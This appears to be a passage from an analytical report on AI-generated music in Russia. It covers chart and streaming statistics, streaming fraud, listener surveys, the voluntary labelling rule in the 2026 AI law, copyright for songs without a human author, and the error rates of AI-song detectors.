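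KION Music's figure is about twice as high. The company said that AI content had reached 30% of music charts since late 2025, but did not say which charts it meant, how long they were or who counted. The only technical detail is about the company's Real Chart, which excludes fully generated songs. Козлова reports that the service screens songs for this chart with Slopless, a browser extension that recognises AI generation with 83% accuracy.

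If KION Music also used Slopless to calculate the 30%, the true share could be much lower. A detector that correctly classifies 83% of AI songs and 83% of human songs would wrongly flag 17% of the songs in a chart with no AI songs. It would flag 30% of the songs in a chart where 20% were AI songs (0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 80%), and 26% in a chart with TopHit's 14%. Detector errors could therefore explain most of the difference between the two figures, unless KION Music's editors corrected them before counting. A different choice of charts could also explain the difference.

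### Many uploads, few plays

Deezer has published the most detailed data on how many AI tracks people upload and how often listeners play them. The figures for June 2025 and April 2026 come from VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*, and those for June 2026 come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
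| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |

These figures imply that other uploads hardly changed, going from about 91,000 a day in June 2025 to 95,000 in April 2026. So far, then, AI tracks have added to human music rather than replaced it. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) repeated the figure of nearly 90,000 a day, so uploads may have levelled off over the summer.

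Despite their numbers, AI tracks draw only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Streaming services pay rights holders according to how often their songs are played, so someone can make money by uploading thousands of generated tracks and having bots play each one a modest number of times. AI has made the tracks almost free to produce. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalty payments.

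If 85% of the latest AI music streams were fake, as in 2025, real people playing AI tracks accounted for only 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Apple Music's figures are similar. According to *AI Music Now Half of All Streaming Uploads* (giacomo.mov, 2026), an Apple executive said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were entirely AI-made but that they received less than 0.5% of listening.

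ForkLog's *Study Reveals 97% of Listeners Cannot Distinguish AI Music from Human Creations* attributes the gap between uploads and plays to fraud. Fraud helps explain why people upload so many songs that nobody wants to hear, but fake plays narrow the gap. Deezer says the gap exists because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The 1–3% therefore results partly from company policy, and AI tracks might do better on a service that recommended them like any other song.

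Another widely reported figure is that AI had a part in almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026. It comes from SubmitHub, a platform musicians use to send songs to playlists and blogs. SubmitHub ran its own detector, SH Labs, on more than a million songs. Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that 23.2% were entirely AI-generated and another 15.3% contained AI elements that people had modified.

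The headline on that article is therefore wrong, since fewer than a quarter of the songs were fully generated. Mixmag Asia's *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (2026) more accurately refers to "signs of AI involvement". It is also doubtful that the result holds worldwide. Deezer alone receives roughly five million tracks a month, based on its April figures, so SubmitHub analysed a minority of new releases. The reports do not explain how it chose them. The difference between SubmitHub's 23% and Deezer's 50% could come from the choice of songs, the detectors, or Deezer's use of peak days.

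Listeners seem to have become less interested in AI music as the supply grew. In Deezer's second survey with Ipsos, published in November 2026, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier. But the share who wanted to filter such songs out also fell, from 45% to 41%, so listeners did not simply turn against AI music. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI tracks from search results. The number of users who turn it on will be a better measure of how much they mind AI music than either survey.

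### Why AI songs become hits

AI songs have become hits in Russia, where 77% say they have no AI tracks in their playlists. The simplest explanation is that many listeners do not know when a song is AI-generated. In Deezer's new survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October brought at least one such track with them.

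If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31% of them would have an AI track while believing they had none. Using KION Music's 77% instead of Deezer's 74% would raise that minimum to 34%, which is more than two in five of the Russians who said their playlists had no AI tracks.

The 57% figure may be too high for listeners in general. People who move a music library to a new service may listen more than most. Deezer reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, but even that rate gives a library of 1,000 human songs almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. At that rate, the corrected share would be about 52% if every library had 1,000 songs, and lower if the libraries were larger. Most new subscribers can have an AI track even though AI tracks get so few plays, because one track is a tiny part of a 1,000-song library.

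Other evidence suggests that listeners often do not know when a song is AI-generated. In recognition tests, most people could not reliably tell AI songs from human ones, and the people who release AI songs do not always disclose it. SubmitHub found that submitters had tagged 31% of the AI-generated songs as not AI, although some of these may be human songs that its detector misjudged. AI tracks can also appear under a human musician's name. ForkLog reports that the jazz pianist Jason Moran found a record on Spotify under his name with no piano on it.

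Ignorance does not explain every hit, however. Some of the makers in TopHit's list are bloggers who present their performers as AI characters, and the Snow Maiden has a fan club whose members probably know that she is not a real singer.

A second possible explanation is that a minority, such as these fans, listens to AI music a lot. If AI songs drew 14% of the plays in TopHit's top 500, and all of those plays came from the 23% who say they listen to AI tracks, AI songs would make up 61% of that group's plays of the top 500. This seems too high unless the group also listens to music unusually often. If AI songs drew only 7% of plays, which may be closer to the truth, the figure falls to 30%, which is plausible for fans. A minority could therefore account for much of the AI songs' success, but neither TopHit nor KION Music has published the data on individual listeners needed to check this.

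Recommendations could bring in everyone else, since each play counts towards a chart even if the listener never saves the song. Russian services do not seem to exclude AI tracks from recommendations as a rule, as Deezer does, since Duma member Dmitry Shatunov was still proposing this in late November. The number of AI song plays in Russia that come from recommendations is unknown.

Fake plays are a less convincing explanation for the biggest hits. Deezer's 85% is an average over millions of mostly obscure tracks, and someone who collects royalties through bots has good reason to stay out of the top ten, where people look closely. Real interest also shows up outside streaming. CNews reports that a version of the Russian pop song "Седая ночь" imitating the voice of the American rapper Kanye West had 29 million plays in Shazam. Shazam identifies songs people hear around them, so these were probably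 requests from people who wanted to know what was playing, though they may not all have been Russian. Further down the chart, bots could have lifted some of the 69 AI tracks, and the newspaper's report does not mention any checks for fake plays.

Finally, KION Music's respondents may differ from the people whose plays TopHit counts. The mobile operator MegaFon found that 40% of its subscribers who used music apps in summer 2026 were aged 35–44 and 25% were 45–54, according to Вести.ru. A survey that reached too few people of these ages could misjudge how many listeners play AI songs, but the effect would probably be modest. If, hypothetically, 40% of people aged 35–54 and 10% of everyone else listened to AI tracks, the true share among app users would be about 30%. A sample in which only 43% were aged 35–54 would give 23%. In both cases, most people would say they did not listen to AI tracks.

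The best-supported explanation is that listeners don't know they are playing AI music. Deezer found that its new subscribers' libraries contained AI tracks far more often than streaming users believed theirs did. Recommendations probably add to this, since people know least about songs they did not choose. Some fans also knowingly play AI music, but nobody has counted them. KION Music could do so by comparing its users' listening records with their survey answers, with their permission.

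### How many Russians make music with AI

Many Russians also use AI to make music. In June 2026 the mobile operator Yota published anonymised data on its subscribers' use of services that generate music or process voices. Ведомости's *Россияне стали тратить на 45% больше времени в музыкальных нейросетях* (2026) reported that subscribers had spent 45% more time on these services since the start of the year than in the same period of 2025, and that traffic had grown by more than 20%.

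CNews gave the same percentages as growth "since the start of 2026", which could mean growth from January to May alone. At that rate, a rise of 45% in five months would more than double the figure in a year. Ведомости's version is more likely to be right, because CNews also reported that use was up almost a quarter on May 2025, close to the annual growth in traffic that Ведомости gave.

The music generator Suno accounted for 73% of the audience and 94% of the time spent. About 20% of users went to Vocal Remover, which separates the voice from a recording for use in covers, and 3% used Suno's rival Udio. The fastest growth was in tools for voices and covers, where some of the activity is closer to karaoke than to composing. В городе N's *Нижегородцы стали активнее использовать нейросети для создания музыки* (2026), a local version of Yota's announcement, gives growth of 116% in five months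 for Moises.ai and 65% for Vocal Remover.

Men made up 66% of users and 73% of traffic, and people aged 26–45 accounted for half of traffic and time spent. These are roughly the groups in which VTsIOM found the most support for using AI everywhere. Young people produced only 11% of traffic. Use grew most among people over 56, who spent 150% more time on these services in May 2026 than a year earlier, though they probably started from a very low level.

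Yota's data can show whether its own subscribers are using these services more, and a 45% rise is large enough to suggest real growth. The data cannot show how many Russians make music with AI, because Yota published percentages without numbers of users. A rise from 1,000 people to 1,450 would look the same as a rise from a million to 1.45 million. Yota's subscribers may also differ from other Russians. Its data cover only traffic on its own network, which leaves out home broadband from other companies, and Yota cannot identify the sites that people visit through a VPN, which hides their destination. Results also vary by location, and users in Nizhny Novgorod doubled their time on these services.

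Time on Suno includes listening to songs that other users have shared, as well as making music. Growth in use does not contradict the 59%, because that answer concerned only professionals.

### What creators could lose

The clearest way AI music could harm professionals is by reducing their income. In October 2025, HSE University researchers presented what they described as the first Russian study of generative AI's economic impact on creative professions. The university's *HSE Researchers Assess Creative Industry Losses from Use of GenAI* puts the possible loss at up to one trillion roubles by 2030.

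The estimate covers the 12 creative professions the researchers considered most vulnerable. Programmers and people in advertising and marketing would lose the most, so much of the trillion falls outside art in the ordinary sense. For writers, translators, journalists and composers, the researchers expected AI's penetration to exceed 25%. They estimated the share of generated content in each kind of work and the fall in income for "traditional" creators, those who do not use AI.

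They also deliberately left out AI's benefits, such as higher productivity and easier entry into a profession. If a composer who uses AI takes a commission from one who does not, the estimate includes the second composer's loss but not the first one's gain. The trillion is therefore an upper estimate of what some creators could lose to others and to technology companies, not of what creative work as a whole would lose. The estimate also assumes that traditional creators avoid AI, but most of the creative workers in MTS AI's survey already used it, and many of the people in HSE's calculation could reduce their losses by doing the same.

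An international study by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy was similarly pessimistic. Deezer, which took part, cites the study's estimate that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, are at risk by 2028.

Deezer's listening data do not yet show losses on that scale in music streaming. Even a large share of AI tracks in the catalogue reduces musicians' income only if people play them or if fake plays go undetected. Deezer considers the effect on royalties minimal on its own service, where it removes the fraudulent plays it finds. The loss could be larger in Russia if the AI songs in the charts drew listeners away from human performers. Losses could also come sooner outside streaming, for example in background music for shops and adverts, where buyers often need a suitable sound and do not care who made it.

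## Labelling in Russia: law, platforms and detection

Labelling AI content drew the widest agreement in the KION Music survey, at 93%, and VTsIOM's national figure was 77%. However, Russia's first general law on AI, which President Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026, makes labelling optional. As of early December 2026, the law does not require musicians to disclose that a song is fully generated.

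### From a duty to an option

Early drafts were stricter. In March the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill with a labelling rule for audiovisual material. The law firm KKMP describes a draft that would have required owners of AI services to mark synthetic content in a form that both people and machines could read.

Three Duma deputies wanted to go further with a bill requiring a "Made by AI" mark on everything AI generates, including texts. One of them, Dmitry Gusev, argued that 70% of people cannot tell an AI video from a real one and that a mark would be easy to check and cost nothing. Another deputy, Anton Gorelkin, objected that the sponsors had not said at what stage to add the mark or how anyone would be held responsible for its accuracy. Sostav.ru reported that the Duma rejected the bill in June.

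By early July the main bill no longer required labelling either. According to BFM.ru's *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026), the final version only required platforms to give users the option of labelling. The Duma passed it on 8 July, and the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

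The law lets anyone who uses a large AI model to make audio or visual material attach a warning to it. The user and the company providing the model agree on the format, РИА Новости reported, so marks could differ between generators. Musicians could already write "made with AI" under a song, but the law newly requires large platforms to provide a place for the warning. That duty has not started yet. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, dates the labelling rules from 1 March 2027, although most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026.

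The duty covers sites and apps where users create personal pages and share information in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples. It applies only if they can also carry advertising aimed at people in Russia and have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. The VK social network is an obvious example. Streaming services fit less clearly, because songs usually reach them through record labels and distributors, not listeners' personal pages. The rule may therefore miss the services where most people would hear an AI track.

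### What counts as AI content

The law sets no minimum share of AI in a work. It refers to audio or visual material created using a "large foundation model", which could mean a fully generated song or a human recording with one generated instrument. The labelling rule does not cover text, so a novelist who uses AI gains no new right to a label.

The definition of a large foundation model may matter more for music. According to Pepeliaev Group, such a model must have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Российская газета describes these models as able to write texts and music, draw and analyse data. A general-purpose model that composes a song fits this description, but a generator that makes only songs may not. The law excludes highly specialised AI, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on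 regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Denuo.

This could exclude Suno, by far the most used music generator among Yota's subscribers. The gap does little harm as long as labelling is voluntary. If the Duma later made labels compulsory but kept the definition, makers of AI songs could argue that the rule did not apply to them.

### Attempts to restore the duty

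Two proposals for compulsory labels appeared within weeks of the signing. Парламентская газета's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026) reported a bill by the deputies Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Korniyenko and Mikhail Matveyev. РИА Новости attributes the bill to the Communist group in the Duma. Companies that provide access to large models would have to mark the content those models create. The government would set the format, according to Sostav.ru.

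A working group of the presidential council on civil legislation drafted the other proposal, which would make users responsible for labelling. Sostav.ru reported that the proposal named no agency to set the label's format and set no specific penalty for leaving a label off. The proposal also left unclear who must label a song if one person makes it and another distributes it.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who would label | What they would label | Latest reported stage |
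| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early draft of the AI law | Owners of AI services | Synthetic content | Parliament adopted a voluntary rule instead |
| Gusev and two other deputies | People who post the content | Anything AI generates, including text | Duma rejected it in June |
| The AI law | Users, if they wish | Audio and visual material made with large models | Signed in July; labelling rules start in March 2027 |
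| Communist deputies | Providers of large models | Content that AI created or altered | Introduced in August |
| Council working group | Users of AI models | Images, audio and video | Draft in August |

There seems to have been no news of progress on either August proposal by early December. Dmitry Shatunov's late-November call for separate AI charts also suggests the matter was still open.

### Copyright without a human author

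Labels also affect money, because Russian copyright depends on human creativity. The Civil Code defines an author as the person whose creative labour produced the work. The Supreme Court added in 2019 that an author may use technical means, but that a result made without human creativity, such as footage from an automatic traffic camera, gets no copyright. A song that someone requests in one line and releases unchanged looks much like that footage.

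Harder cases arise when a person does more. Rudenko (2025), in *Правовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта в музыкальной сфере*, divides making music with AI into four steps:

1. deciding to create a piece;
2. writing the request;
3. comparing the results and choosing one;
4. reworking the result, building it into a larger piece, or giving the software one's own work to start from.

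Rudenko points out that someone who commissions a song from a composer also takes the first three steps, but rarely claims to be its co-author. Only the fourth step is clearly creative. Under this test, SDP's AI setting of a Yesenin poem has no living author if the people behind SDP only picked the best version. If they rewrote part of the melody, they have a claim to their own contribution.

Rudenko suggests that people who stop at the third step could still hold economic rights, as a film producer does, without being called authors. This is not settled law, and the comparison is imperfect because a producer normally gets rights through contracts with the film's authors, while a fully generated song has no author to sign one.

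In practice, a person who copied a generated song would have to show that no human had created it, because courts presume that a work came from creative labour until someone proves otherwise. The best evidence would be the maker's own label saying "made entirely by AI". Makers who voluntarily add such a label therefore weaken their own claim to royalties.

Applicants for copyright registration in the United States must disclose their use of AI to the Copyright Office. Russian copyright does not depend on registration, so makers in Russia reach no similar point at which they must disclose it. Rudenko describes how the US office refused to register a picture whose maker had spent more than a week on it and written over a hundred prompts. The office had found that the same detailed prompt produced different images each time, and concluded that prompts alone give a person too little control.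 In another case, it protected the text of a comic book but not the generated pictures.

The July law did not settle who owns AI works. Denuo reports that the drafters removed the rules on copyright in such works after criticism from the presidential council. Providers of large models must now tell users who owns the rights to what they generate, but a notice can't create rights that the Civil Code does not recognise. For example, the design firm Artemy Lebedev Studio, in its terms for an AI logo generator, grants customers an exclusive licence to their logos but does not guarantee that copyright can protect them.

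Specialists may not always insist on a human author. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues (2023) surveyed participants at a copyright conference. Two thirds thought AI was incapable of creative work, but half of those meant only the AI of the time.

The law favours developers over musicians on training. Both law firms say the copyright exception for training covers only "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian-controlled AI, though iXBT.com's *Искусственный интеллект в России будет работать по новым правилам* (2026) presents it as general. Developers of these models may train them on works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly available, and Denuo expects them to pay nothing. The lead singer of Pizza had asked for the opposite in July. The council's working group would partly meet that demand, with a one-off payment to rights holders and a right to forbid training altogether.

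### What streaming services do

Services have no legal duty to label AI tracks, so each decides whether to label them, leave them out of charts, recommend them less or treat them like any other song. Denuo notes that a platform may also require disclosure in its own rules, which would then bind users by contract.

KION Music's two charts can together act as an implicit AI label. If a popular song is in the general chart but missing from the Real Chart, listeners may conclude that AI made it. An artist whom the service excludes by mistake therefore loses a chart place, and listeners may also wrongly think that AI made the song.

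Deezer goes further by also labelling AI tracks and not recommending them. Shatunov proposed that Russian services do the same, but this does not show how Yandex Music, VK Music or the streaming service Zvuk treat such tracks now. VK may have a practical reason to start labelling first, because it will probably have to offer labels on its social network from March 2027 and could use the same ones in VK Music.

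### Three ways to label a song

The simplest method is to ask the person uploading a song to tick a box saying whether AI made it. This costs almost nothing, and the maker knows things that software can't detect from the audio, such as who wrote the lyrics. But some makers will lie, as SubmitHub's figures suggest, and a distributor uploading thousands of songs may not know. The Russian law relies on people declaring their use of AI, which those with the most to hide have the least reason to do.

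Another way is for the generator to mark its own output. It can add a note to the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the sound, such as the title and artist's name, but converting the file to another format can erase the note. The generator can also add a watermark, which is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the sound itself that people cannot hear but software can find. Heavy editing or re-recording the song through a microphone may still damage the watermark.

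Sostav.ru reports that keeping a machine-readable mark intact after editing and re-uploading is still an unsolved problem. People can also use foreign services that add no mark, or run a generator on their own computer and switch the mark off, so a missing mark does not prove that a work was made without AI. A mark can mislead too, since a singer who adds one generated drum part to a human recording may carry the generator's watermark into the finished song.

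The last method, detection, needs no cooperation from anyone. Developers train a detector on many human and AI recordings to recognise statistical traces that generators leave in the sound. The detector then gives each new song a score. Unlike an honest declaration, this score is only an estimate, so the service chooses a threshold above which it treats a song as AI-made. Lowering the threshold catches more AI songs but also mislabels more human ones. Detectors also tend to do worse on songs from generators they were not trained on, and they may misjudge songs that combine a human voice with a generated backing.

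### Slopless and the Real Chart

Козлова reports 83% accuracy for Slopless, the detector behind the Real Chart, but how reliable its results are depends on how many of the songs are AI-made.

Suppose a chart has 100 tracks and 30 are fully AI-generated, the share KION Music estimates. Suppose also that Slopless correctly classifies 83% of AI tracks and 83% of human ones.

- It correctly flags 0.83 × 30, or about 25 AI tracks, and misses 5.
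- It wrongly flags 0.17 × 70, or about 12 human tracks, and passes 58.

Of the 37 flagged tracks, about a third are human-made. Of the 63 that pass, 5 (8%) are AI. If the service relied on Slopless alone, the Real Chart would leave out a dozen human songs and still contain some AI ones.

A flag is less reliable when AI tracks make up a smaller share of the total. With TopHit's share of 14%, Slopless would flag about 12 AI tracks for every 15 human ones, so more than half of the flagged tracks would be human. If half the tracks were AI-generated, only about one flagged track in six would be human.

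The 83% figure could also describe very different detectors. If it means that Slopless judged 83 of 100 tracks correctly in a mix like this one, the 17 mistakes could all be AI tracks that it missed, which would harm no human artist, or all be human tracks that it flagged as AI. An artist would want to know which, but the published figure does not separate the two kinds of mistake.

KION Music's music editors decide disputed cases, so some of the 12 human tracks would return to the chart. The number depends on what the company treats as disputed and how the editors decide. Most listeners in recognition tests did little better than chance, and editors who only listen may not do much better. If the editors reviewed every flagged track and were right three times in four, they would restore 9 of the 12 human tracks but also let 6 of the 25 AI tracks back in. The chart would then have 78 tracks,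 11 of them (14%) AI-generated.

Editors can do better if they look for other evidence, such as separate recordings of each instrument, concert footage or the songwriter's own account. This takes time, though, and the list changes daily. The 5 AI tracks that Slopless missed would probably reach the editors only if somebody complained.

### Whether labels are worth it

The main argument for labels is that listeners have a right to choose. Many people care who made a song, but most of them cannot tell by listening. A label gives them this information, and other listeners can ignore it.

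Fair competition is a stronger argument for separate charts than for AI labels. A generator can produce songs far faster than a band, and labelling those songs doesn't slow it down or free places on the chart. Labels would help human performers only if they led enough listeners to choose human performers instead. That could happen, since people often rate the same work lower when they believe AI made it.

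But the same reaction means that a singer whose music is wrongly labelled as AI may lose listeners. It is harder for a beginner who records alone at home to prove they made their music themselves than for a star with a studio and a record company. Supporters can reply that services should use better detectors, notify artists before labelling a song and offer a quick appeal. Deezer says its own detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks. Even at that rate, a service that received 95,000 human tracks a day could mislabel up to nine or ten of them, so it would still need an appeal process.

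The other serious objection is that no clear line separates human songs from AI ones. A rule that covered every use of AI would put the same label on a song whose vocals were cleaned up with AI and a song generated from a one-line request. The label would soon appear on so many recordings that listeners would learn little from it. Separate labels for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" music, as the record industry proposes, would help, but someone would still have to decide where assistance ends and generation begins.

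A label only for fully generated tracks is easier to defend. More than 75% of (Uni)verse's respondents wanted one, it would not affect most working musicians, and it matches the rule for the Real Chart. Makers could try to avoid the label by changing a few notes. A possible answer is to apply Rudenko's fourth step and ask whether a person substantially reworked the result or built it into something of their own. This would still require judgement, but for far fewer songs.

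Gorelkin's question of who is responsible for a wrong label applies to any compulsory scheme. A workable rule could punish deliberate false declarations but not honest mistakes, and treat a detector's flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The voluntary rule avoids the question but disadvantages makers who disclose their use of AI, because a label can lower their ratings while competitors who say nothing keep the benefit of the doubt.
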